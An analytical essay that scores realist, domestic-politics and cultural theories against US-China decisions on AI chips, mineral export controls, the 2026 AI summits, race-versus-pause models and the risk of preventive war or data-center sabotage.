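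Data centers abroad are better evidence. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had a US license for up to 100,000 H200s but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. A Chinese lab can train a model just as well on chips in Malaysia, but Washington can cut off access to them more easily than to chips in China. If Beijing mainly feared dependence on the United States, it should have preferred the chips at home. Keeping them abroad makes more sense if Beijing wanted to protect Huawei's sales to mainland data centers. It would also make sense if officials believed their own warnings about remote shutdown and wanted American hardware out of Chinese networks.

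Bargaining is a simpler explanation for Beijing's policy changes. Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) connects the January approvals to Trump's planned April visit. Refusing the H20 may also have helped China get a better offer. In July 2025 Rhodium Group pointed out that if Washington relaxed its limits as Chinese chips improved, Beijing would gain by promoting Chinese chips. Five months later Trump offered the H200. But Beijing then kept most H200s out, so winning a better offer can't have been its only aim.

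The evidence suggests that China chose its general policy to avoid dependence, and that the interests of chipmakers and ministries shaped the details. Culture explains little that these two factors do not.

### Why the response was quiet in 2022 and strong in 2025

China's mineral controls are easier to study because the Ministry of Commerce publishes them. The next table gives the time between an American step and China's next major mineral control.

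| American step | Chinese mineral control | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 7, 2022 | Licenses for gallium and germanium, July 3, 2023 | 269 |
| Controls on memory chips and chipmaking tools, December 2, 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, December 3, 2024 | 1 |
| Tariffs, April 2, 2025 | Licenses for seven rare earths, April 4, 2025 | 2 |
| Entity List rules extended to subsidiaries, September 29, 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls, October 9, 2025 | 10 |

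After the 2022 controls, China protested and filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. It did not restrict any minerals for almost nine months, and even then it may have been responding to Dutch limits on chipmaking machines published three days earlier. By 2025 it was willing to interrupt production in American factories.

The balance of power in minerals had hardly changed, because China refined about 90 percent of the world's rare earths in both years. China's position in chips had improved. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, so Beijing had somewhat less to fear from further American controls.

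Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University, one of China's best-known realists, argues in *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019) that the quality of political leadership largely determines whether a state rises, but China's leader had not changed either. Xi did fill the Politburo Standing Committee with allies two weeks after the 2022 controls, which may have made him more willing to risk a trade war.

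Culture can't explain the difference, because Chinese beliefs about the century of humiliation don't change in three years. A theorist who stressed those beliefs should have expected defiance in 2022, when the United States announced that it would hold back China's most advanced technology.

The provocation was much bigger in 2025, when American tariffs on most Chinese goods reached 145%. That explains the strength of China's response in April, but not the ban of December 2024, which came a day after an American chip rule narrower than the 2022 one. New State Council regulations on exports of goods with civil and military uses had taken effect on December 1, 2024, two days before the ban. Allison's second model, in which governments act through the procedures they already have, fits this timing well. The government had published the regulations in October, so a forecaster could have anticipated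 them.

The October 2025 controls went further and copied Washington's claim to authority over goods made abroad, a clear example of the imitation that Waltz predicted. Foreign companies would need a Chinese license to export certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. Officials would review applications case by case if they involved the most advanced chips or AI with potential military uses.

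### What the truce paused

When Beijing paused the October controls for a year, Washington paused its rule on subsidiaries. China's April 2025 license requirement stayed in force. American imports of the rare-earth compounds and metals it covers averaged 19.3 metric tons a month from November 2025 to September 2026, about 75% less than the average of 76.8 before the requirement, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump's China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026)). Some American buyers may have found other suppliers. But Chinese officials can also reduce exports by approving licenses slowly, without announcing any new restriction.

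### The reaction to the remote-access rule

The American rule of November 2026 restricted the foreign data centers that Chinese labs had come to rely on. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its rented foreign computing.

The Ministry of Commerce promised on November 17 to "take countermeasures" if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Its language was stronger than in June, when it responded to an earlier American move on chip loopholes by urging Washington to correct its practices (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026).

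But a week after the November threat, the ministry extended its pause of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports until January 27, 2027, while keeping a separate ban on sales to American military users. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

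Similarly, the ministry had earlier promised "all necessary measures" on October 20, after Washington told federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)), but on November 9 it extended the pause on rare-earth controls. Its threats were therefore poor predictors of its next step on minerals. But both extensions last only about two months, compared with a year for the original pauses, so Beijing can renew the pressure in January.

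The loss of rented chips also makes the H200s in Hong Kong more valuable. A realist should now expect Beijing to admit many more of them, unless Huawei can make up the loss. A cultural theorist should expect Beijing to keep resisting, and a domestic-politics theorist should ask whether AI companies have gained influence over the ministries. Forecasters could predict whether at least half of the stockpile will reach the mainland by June 30, 2027, though they would probably need leaks to learn the answer.

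### What outsiders cannot see

No reporting on Beijing's refusals of the H20 and H200 is comparable to the reporting on Megaspeed. Outsiders do not know whether Huawei asked for the refusals, which ministries objected or what Xi thought. Even the content of the orders is uncertain. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) describes the instruction to buy only when "necessary" as deliberately vague. The day after news of the customs order, specialists at Trivium China were still asking what it meant (*Will China block H200 imports or not?*, 2026).

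Much of the firmer evidence comes from the United States, where Nvidia has to report its revenue and a House committee released the license records. In July 2026 the American export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

This uncertainty can turn a good score into a bad one. An 80% forecast that China would approve H200 purchases by the end of January 2026 would have earned a Brier score of 0.04, based on Reuters' reports of approvals that month. An 80% forecast that a large delivery would arrive by then would have scored 0.64.

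The table below scores China's decisions the same way as the American ones, using hypothetical forecasts based only on what was public two weeks before each decision or deadline.

| Question | Answer | Structural realism | Domestic politics | Strategic culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2022: restrict minerals over the chip controls? | No | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| April 2025: restrict rare earths? | Yes | 80% | 80% | 80% |
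| August 2025: discourage H20 purchases? | Yes | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| October 2025: widen the rare-earth controls? | Yes | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| November 2025: pause the wider controls? | Yes | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| January 2026: stop H200s at customs? | Yes | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Summer 2026: let large companies import some H200s? | Yes | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| By November 6, 2026: allow large-scale H200 imports? | No | 80% | 20% | 20% |
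| November 2026: let the gallium ban return? | No | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Average Brier score | | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Domestic politics again scores best, but its lead depends on a guess that chipmakers had more influence than AI companies. Its two confident forecasts about blocking the H200 were based on that guess, and the main evidence for it was the earlier refusal of the H20. A forecaster unwilling to infer influence from behavior would have said 50% both times, and the theory would have scored 0.27, worse than always saying 50%. Realism's score also depends on which version of the theory is used. A realist who assumed that Beijing put independence ahead of computing power would have expected it to refuse American chips every time, and would have scored 0.31.

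The choice of questions matters as much. Suppose the question about the November 2025 pause had instead been whether American rare-earth imports would average at least half their old level over the next eleven months, which they did not. If each theory had given this question the same probability as it gave the pause, strategic culture would have had the best score at 0.26, followed by domestic politics at 0.29 and realism at 0.33.

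## Racing or agreeing: AI development and the summits of 2026

Most American and Chinese decisions about chips and minerals were moves against the other country. But Trump and Xi also met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. All three families of theory predicted a race. Whether they also predicted the first agreements depends on what the two governments agreed to, which is less than the headlines suggest.

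### What the two governments promised

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included the point in its summary of the meeting. The two governments had last held official talks on AI that May, and they held no more for over two years (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

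Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start new AI talks, the first under Trump, according to *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner 2026). Officials held them shortly before Xi visited Washington that September. The White House then announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents (White House 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*). Beijing confirmed the channel, but the two governments issued separate statements. The White House did not define an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications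 at a later date, according to *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (The New Indian Express 2026).

The evidence from Shenzhen is thinner. The claim that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" comes from an aggregator's report, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The account of an understanding on humans in military decisions comes from a television interview that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the next day. China's official summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither. It quotes Xi as wanting AI to remain "under human control", but presents this as his own view. It does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so it did not leave out agreements in general.

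| Date | Promise | Who has confirmed it | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments | None |
| May 2026 | Hold official AI talks | Both governments | Outsiders can see whether officials meet |
| September 2026 | Open a channel for AI incidents | Both governments | None announced |
| November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" | Neither government's published account | None announced |
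| November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions | Bessent | None announced |

Neither government has published a signed text of any of these promises. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither has explained how the military understanding will work. A forecaster who gave a 90% chance to "an agreement on AI in 2026" would therefore have scored well, but would so far be doing badly if the question had required a signed agreement.

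### Cheap promises

Structural realists expect rivals to accept only limits that each side can check or that require it to give up little. Nobody can tell from the wreckage whether a person approved a strike, so the promises would have to require each side to give up little. The nuclear promise meets that condition, since hardly any leader would want a computer to start a nuclear war. The incident channel does too. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations for designing one, proposes that it be voluntary, include no enforceable commitments and give neither side an "asymmetric advantage". If both sides gain equally, concern about relative gains gives neither a reason to refuse, however hostile they are.

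It is harder to judge how much the military promise would constrain each army, because Bessent worded it in two ways. A rule about "any" military decision would ban air defenses that fire faster than a person can react and drones that pick targets after losing radio contact. Realists would not expect either army to give these up. A rule about "major" military actions would let both armies keep them.

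Realism explains the timing less well. Neither government would have given up more by agreeing to a hotline in 2025 than in 2026, yet the two held no official AI talks in 2025. A realist could answer that more capable models had since made accidents more dangerous to both. Researchers at Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly say that "mutual interest, not mutual trust" has kept their unofficial AI talks with Chinese experts going. The realist's answer is plausible, but it depends on the dangers of the technology, which the distribution of power does not determine.

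### Leaders who wanted a success

In the domestic account, Trump needed something to announce. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, notes that Trump's party had just lost seats in the midterm elections. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that both sides might want to start with something "relatively easy" to show results. Chen was talking about farm trade, but a promise about military AI is even easier because no company has to give up a sale. Bessent offered no specifics on trade after the meeting and listed the AI understanding among the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne. An American official looking for a success would have had more reason than Beijing to publicize that understanding.

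Domestic politics also helps explain a contradiction in September. On the morning of his White House talks with Xi, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). The next night the White House announced the incident channel, which Bessent had worked on with Chinese officials the weekend before. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Kratsios had little to object to in the channel because it came without rules, and it still gave Bessent a result.

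We can predict from a leader's wish for good news that a summit will produce an announcement, but not what the announcement will contain. If a realist had given an 85% chance to a 2026 AI agreement that required little of either side, and a domestic-politics theorist had given it 90%, the agreement would have changed the odds between their theories by only about 6%. A limit that required major sacrifices and that neither side could verify would be much better evidence, because realists would not expect one.

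### Different ideas of what talks are for

A cultural theorist would look at how each side approached the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to use the earlier official talks mainly to steady relations with Washington, as it had once used climate talks. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which was more concerned with national security. These approaches may reflect the agencies involved as much as any cultural tradition.

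Culture helps explain how each government presented the agreements, but it would have been little help in predicting them. In Shenzhen, Trump promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). This hostility to global rules also sounds cultural, but in 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority far more power over atomic energy than anyone in these talks proposed for AI. Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race (Asia Times 2026).

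Whether the channel lasts will be a better test. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that such arrangements survive when officials meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and see some value in them. Their model is the talks between the two militaries about safety at sea. China canceled those talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and resumed them in 2024. Forecasters should therefore not assume the AI channel will stay open in a crisis.

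### When self-interest favors a halt

The agreements of 2026 did not slow AI development. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) disputes the common view that no agreement could slow it because each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. The paper models two states that could build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically important work. Each state chooses either to race or to pause, which means taking every precaution and so going more slowly. In the model, a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI it has built.

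Winning safely is worth 1. If the rival wins safely, a state gets 1 - W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose C, so C = 4 means that the catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good. For a state with a chance P of winning:

value = P × [s - (1 - s)C] + (1 - P) × [r(1 - W) - (1 - r)C]

Here s is the state's own level of safety and r is its rival's. Each is 1 for pausing and 0.85 for racing.

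Suppose the United States and China are equally capable, the loser gets nothing (W = 1), and the parameter for uncertainty about the technology is low, at 0.1. If both race or both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%. When China pauses and C is 4, racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 - 0.15 × 4), or about 0.20, to the United States, while pausing is worth 0.50. The next table gives the American values for three levels of C.

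| C | China pauses: US races | China pauses: US pauses | China races: US races | China races: US pauses | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Race |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | -0.18 | -0.31 | Do what China does |
| 10 | -0.53 | 0.50 | -1.08 | -1.04 | Pause |

Racing is the best reply to a pausing rival only while C is below about 1.6, but it is the best reply to a racing rival until C reaches about 8.9. Between those values, the United States should pause only if it is confident enough that China will too. The minimum probability it needs to assign to China pausing is 79% at C = 2 and 31% at C = 4. Talks could therefore matter even without inspections, if they made each government more confident that the other would pause.

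The results also depend on who is ahead. If the United States would win 73% of the time when both make the same choice, it should match a Chinese pause once C passes about 0.4, but China should match an American one only once C passes 2.8. The country that is behind is harder to persuade because racing is its best chance of catching up. A smaller prize lowers the thresholds, which fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9 when the two countries are equal again and W is 0.7.

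### What the model leaves out

In this model, two states that pause each still have an even chance of building superintelligence first, which is why mutual restraint is worth 0.50. A permanent ban would remove that chance, so its value would depend on how content each state was with the world as it is.

The model also cannot represent cheating. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a halt could be unworkable without verification, even if it suited both states. They treat each country as a single actor, but concede that an American party trying to win the next election may act against the United States' long-term interest.

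The model uses one number to set both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it, which may be its least realistic feature. A leader could think that racing is much faster but not very dangerous. If the risk of losing control is 5% instead of 15%, and racing still gives an 82% chance against a rival that pauses, the thresholds rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to 6.8 and 32. Two realists who agreed about each state's chips and warheads could therefore make opposite forecasts because they disagreed about how dangerous leaders believe the technology to be, a belief outside the scope of structural realism.

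Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit that year. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The paper's evidence mostly concerns experts, voters and leaders who have since left office, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good". Xi talks more about keeping it under control, but if Trump described Xi's position correctly in September, Xi did not want new limits either. For now a forecaster should assume that both leaders see C as low, or the risk as small, and predict racing. A serious accident could change that forecast within weeks, even if the balance of power stayed the same.

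### Talk of a race as a weapon at home

Leaders may also talk about a race because it helps them win arguments at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the claim that a country must give up safety rules to beat its rival. Abiri argues that the claim survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. OpenAI, for example, warned the US government in 2025 of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The same year, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the ban's supporters said the United States would otherwise lose to China.

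People who benefit from an argument may still believe it. The argument also has limits, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state rules. Abiri adds that the measured gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any lead gained through deregulation would not last. But a realist could treat a narrow lead as a reason to hurry.

Trump's record is stronger evidence for Abiri's view. He rejected a slowdown because he wanted to stay ahead of China, yet he allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip. The two decisions could be consistent if such sales keep China dependent on American technology, but a wish to please technology companies is a simpler explanation.

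Opponents of the race have had little success in Congress so far. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a November article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for it. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Casar has said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. Newsweek reported that Sanders again called for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December.

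The Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Trump can veto a ban, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. An American law also could not bind Chinese laboratories. Realists would therefore expect Washington to refuse a ban unless its leaders feared losing control enough to stop alone, which in the example means a C of about 8.9. Domestic-politics theorists would reach the same forecast by counting votes, although in a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The two groups are more likely to disagree about whether either chamber will hold a floor vote on Casar's narrower ban by the end of 2027. Voting on a bill that Trump can veto would not reduce American power and would let members of Congress show voters where they stand, so a domestic-politics theorist has reason to expect a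 vote, while realism implies no forecast either way.

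## Crises over chips, data centers and Taiwan

No rivalry over AI has yet led to war, so forecasts of a violent crisis over compute rely on theory and analogies with other wars. They deserve less confidence than forecasts about chip licenses.

Such a crisis could take three forms. China could blockade or seize Taiwan, cutting off access to its chip factories. One state could sabotage the other's data centers with malware, agents or missiles. Or one could suddenly cut off chips or minerals that the other needs, as China did with rare earths in 2025. The United States and China have experienced only the third kind, and they ended it by bargaining. In March 2026, during a war with the United States that was not about AI, Iran bombed Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates.

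### Why states fight when a deal would be better

War destroys things that both sides want. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why two governments would fight when they could agree beforehand to something like the expected result.

Suppose the United States and China disagree over something worth 100. China has a 40% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the value. Fighting is then worth 0.40 × 80 = 32 to China and 0.60 × 80 = 48 to the United States. Both would prefer any deal that gives China between 32 and 52 to war. Such deals exist whenever war would destroy some of the value.

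States can still miss such deals if they hide what they know. If Washington thinks China has only a 10% chance of winning, it expects 72 from a war and will concede at most 28. China knows that its chance is 40% and refuses anything below 32. It can't just announce its strength, because a weaker China would say the same, and proving it might give away its plans. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japanese spies had learned how weak Russia's forces in Asia were, while Russian leaders were sure that Japan would not dare to attack. Japan could not correct this belief without endangering its plan. AI may make such errors more likely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that satellites can show a data center's size but not the abilities of the AI inside.

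A deal can also fail because of a commitment problem, in which one side will have reason to break the deal once power has shifted. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised not to press Germany's ally Austria in the Balkans, but nobody could have held a stronger Russia to that promise. Fearon stresses that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

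### When a declining state strikes first

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a condition for such an attack. Let p be the rising state's chance of winning a war today, Δ the amount by which that chance will soon rise, and d the share of the stakes that war destroys. If the declining state fights now, it can expect:

(1 - p)(1 - d)

If it waits, the rising state will insist on at least what it could then win by fighting, which is (p + Δ)(1 - d). A promise to take less would not be credible. The declining state therefore gets at most:

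1 - (p + Δ)(1 - d)

Fighting now is better when the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to:

Δ(1 - d) > d

This version leaves out whatever the declining state could gain before power shifts, so it applies to governments that care mainly about the long run.

Suppose China expects AI to raise the American chance of winning a war from 60% to 95%, and war would again destroy 20% of the value at stake. The left side of the inequality is 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28, which is more than 0.20, so China attacks. If the total value is 100, fighting now is worth 32 to China and waiting is worth at most 24. If AI would raise the American chance only to 80%, waiting is worth up to 36 and China holds back.

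| Share of the stakes that war destroys | Smallest shift that makes attacking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2 percentage points |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 40% | 67 points |
| 50% | 100 points |

A nuclear war would destroy far more than half of what is at stake, so the condition seems to rule out a preventive attack that would probably lead to nuclear war. The exception would be an AI lead that let the United States disarm China's nuclear forces. A later war would then do the United States almost no damage, and it could demand 95% of what is at stake. China would get at most 5% by waiting, so it would do better to fight now unless the war destroyed more than 87.5% of what is at stake.

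Beijing could not be sure that an American lead would be decisive. Suppose a war now would destroy 20%. Waiting is worth up to 52 to China if the lead turns out not to matter, and 5 if it is decisive. China should then attack only if it thinks the chance of a decisive lead is above 43%.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three things a rival would have to believe: that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States wants to use that lead against the rival. If Beijing gave each of these a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would see about a 22% chance that all three were true.

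Patell and Guest also explain why American reassurance might not work. A penalty large enough to restrain Washington today could look trivial beside the gains from dominance. Intentions can also change if a new president takes office or the same one becomes more ambitious with overwhelming power. They think reassurance is more practical when rivals are uncertain, because it then only has to reduce their fear below the point at which they would attack.

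### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon concludes that being first to advanced AI is unlikely to bring a military advantage that would justify a preemptive attack. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, without having rehearsed the whole operation. If the attack needed 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9% chance of working, all would work only 37% of the time. Even a perfect missile defense would not be enough, because a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its rival's cities.

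He compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. A forecaster who compares only American and Chinese forces could therefore misjudge a crisis over Taiwan, which may matter more to Beijing than to Washington.

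Others are less sure that deterrence would survive. The LessWrong essay estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage if it alone built superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about what superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. They add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis.

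Leaders' beliefs about the technology matter more for a forecast than whether those beliefs are correct. Rendall and colleagues expect most policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it, which makes a preventive war unlikely for now. But that could change quickly if one country's AI were visibly speeding up its own development.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) also judges war unlikely. It considers a state more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This fits Powell's condition, because a state about to lose a monopoly is declining. The United States, as the current leader, could then be the attacker.

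### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to prevent a bid for AI dominance without a war. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), no state would try to dominate through AI because it would expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals could start by secretly spoiling a training run and go as far as bombing data centers. Hatz describes the idea as an adaptation of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side starts a nuclear war because neither would survive it. The proposal also calls for clear steps of escalation and for data centers that are far from cities and open enough for rivals to see what is happening inside.

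Threats of secret sabotage are easier to believe because the attacker would lose little by carrying them out. But according to the table, a state that would lose only 2% of the stakes by attacking should attack over any expected shift of more than about two points, and a rival's ordinary progress could cause a shift that large. Sabotage also gains less than the condition assumes, because the victim can repair the damage and try again, whereas fighting in Powell's model settles the dispute permanently. The Stuxnet malware, for example, wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010 but only delayed Iran's nuclear program.

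Critics doubt that states could tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal understates how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is about to achieve dominance, that spies would detect a real bid 80% of the time, and that they would raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. An alarm would then be right only about 30% of the time, below the 43% that China needed in the earlier example. The target could also be in a neutral country, since Chinese companies rent computing power abroad.

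*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says there is no obvious red line either. The essay is by one of three RAND researchers who had earlier criticized the proposal. One possible line is the point when AI begins to improve itself, but Rendall and colleagues say this has arguably already happened, since AI agents do a crucial part of AI engineering. Neither government has treated this as a reason to attack.

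The RAND researcher's essay also argues that the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. They may be right that states would act. But a government that believes its survival is at stake may accept some sabotage and keep going, so it is safer to predict that sabotage will happen than that it will deter anyone.

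MAIM requires each side's data centers to stay vulnerable, so governments' building plans will show whether they accept it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient instead. A structural realist should expect both governments to protect their data centers. A domestic-politics theorist would expect little protection unless the government paid for it, because American companies choose most of the sites.

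### The oil embargo of 1941

The nearest precedent for a cut-off that led to war is the American oil embargo on Japan. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, a French colony from which they could threaten the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. On July 26 President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from American companies, and it now needed the US government's permission to use its dollars to pay for that oil.

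Roosevelt feared that a complete cut-off would drive Japan to seize the Dutch oil fields, and the policy he approved still allowed sales of lower-grade fuel. But officials from the State, Treasury and Justice departments controlled Japan's frozen money, and Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, and his colleagues never released any of it for oil. Roosevelt was away for part of August. By early September, when Secretary of State Cordell Hull confirmed that Japan was getting no oil, relaxing the policy would have looked weak. The historian Irvine Anderson called the embargo "a bureaucratic reflex", but Waldo Heinrichs, another historian, thought Roosevelt wanted it to be complete, partly to discourage Japan from attacking the Soviet Union.

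Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor on July 31 that Japan's oil would last two years, or a year and a half if it went to war. Japanese planners also expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in 1941 to about 30% in 1944, as the United States finished the ships it was building. In Powell's terms, Japan was a declining state whose leaders knew how soon it would weaken.

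Washington wanted Japan to leave China as well as Indochina, and the army, led by War Minister Tojo Hideki, refused. Many admirals doubted that Japan could win a long war. But the navy had justified its budgets for decades by preparing to fight the United States, and in October Navy Minister Oikawa Koshiro would not say openly that the navy could not win. He left the decision to Prime Minister Konoe Fumimaro, who resigned within days. Tojo replaced him, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7.

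Structural realism explains why Japan sought another source of oil and why it moved before its stocks ran down. It explains less well why a state that wanted to survive attacked a country whose economy was over five times as large. A realist can answer that Japanese leaders thought giving up China would ruin their country too, but a forecaster would have needed to know about this belief to predict the attack. Domestic politics explains why the embargo was so tight and why no one in Tokyo stopped the war.

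Japan's army was not always willing to fight against the odds. After losing badly to Soviet troops in 1939, it stopped fighting them, and Japan signed a neutrality pact with Moscow in April 1941. This record weakens a cultural explanation based on Tojo's reported remark to Konoe that a man must sometimes jump with his eyes closed from the terrace of Kiyomizu, a temple built above a steep drop.

American officials misjudged how Japan would respond. On November 27 Stanley Hornbeck, the State Department's senior adviser on Asia, offered odds of five to one that the United States and Japan would not be at war by December 15. Those odds imply a 17% chance of war, which gives a Brier score of 0.69.

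Cutting off a country's chips is less likely to lead to war than cutting off its oil, because a navy burns its oil while a chip keeps working for years. Losing access to new chips therefore slows a country's AI development but doesn't stop it. War is also less likely because China makes some AI chips of its own, and because the United States and China now both have nuclear weapons. Stocks of rare-earth magnets are more like oil because factories use them up, so a forecaster in a minerals crisis should try to find out how many months of supply the target country has left.

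### Do Taiwan's chip factories deter an attack?

Many people in Taiwan call the chip industry a "silicon shield". They argue that China would not risk destroying factories it needs, and that the United States would have to defend them. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cut China's economic output by 16.7% in the first year and America's by 6.7%. For a blockade, the estimates were 8.9% and 3.3%.

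American controls have weakened this argument as it applies to China. Customers in mainland China provided about 20% of the revenue of TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, in 2019 and about 11% in 2024. In November 2024 Washington ordered TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. Beijing has also kept out most H200s, which TSMC makes. The less China gets from Taiwan's factories, the less it would lose by cutting them off, while American AI companies would lose most of their new chips. A structural realist who cares about relative gains should therefore expect strict chip controls to make a blockade somewhat more likely.

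Capturing the factories is a weaker motive, because they need foreign machines, chemicals and software, as well as thousands of experienced engineers. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them unable to operate. Powell also shows that when states bargain over a source of power, a small gain in strength does not make war unavoidable. If war would destroy 20% of the stakes, control of the factories would have to shift the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war unavoidable, and factories that don't run would not shift it that much.

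The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dependence on trade encourages peace when a state expects the trade to continue and war when it expects to be cut off. Japan in 1941 fits this well. If Copeland is right, China's dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island only while Beijing expects to keep getting them.

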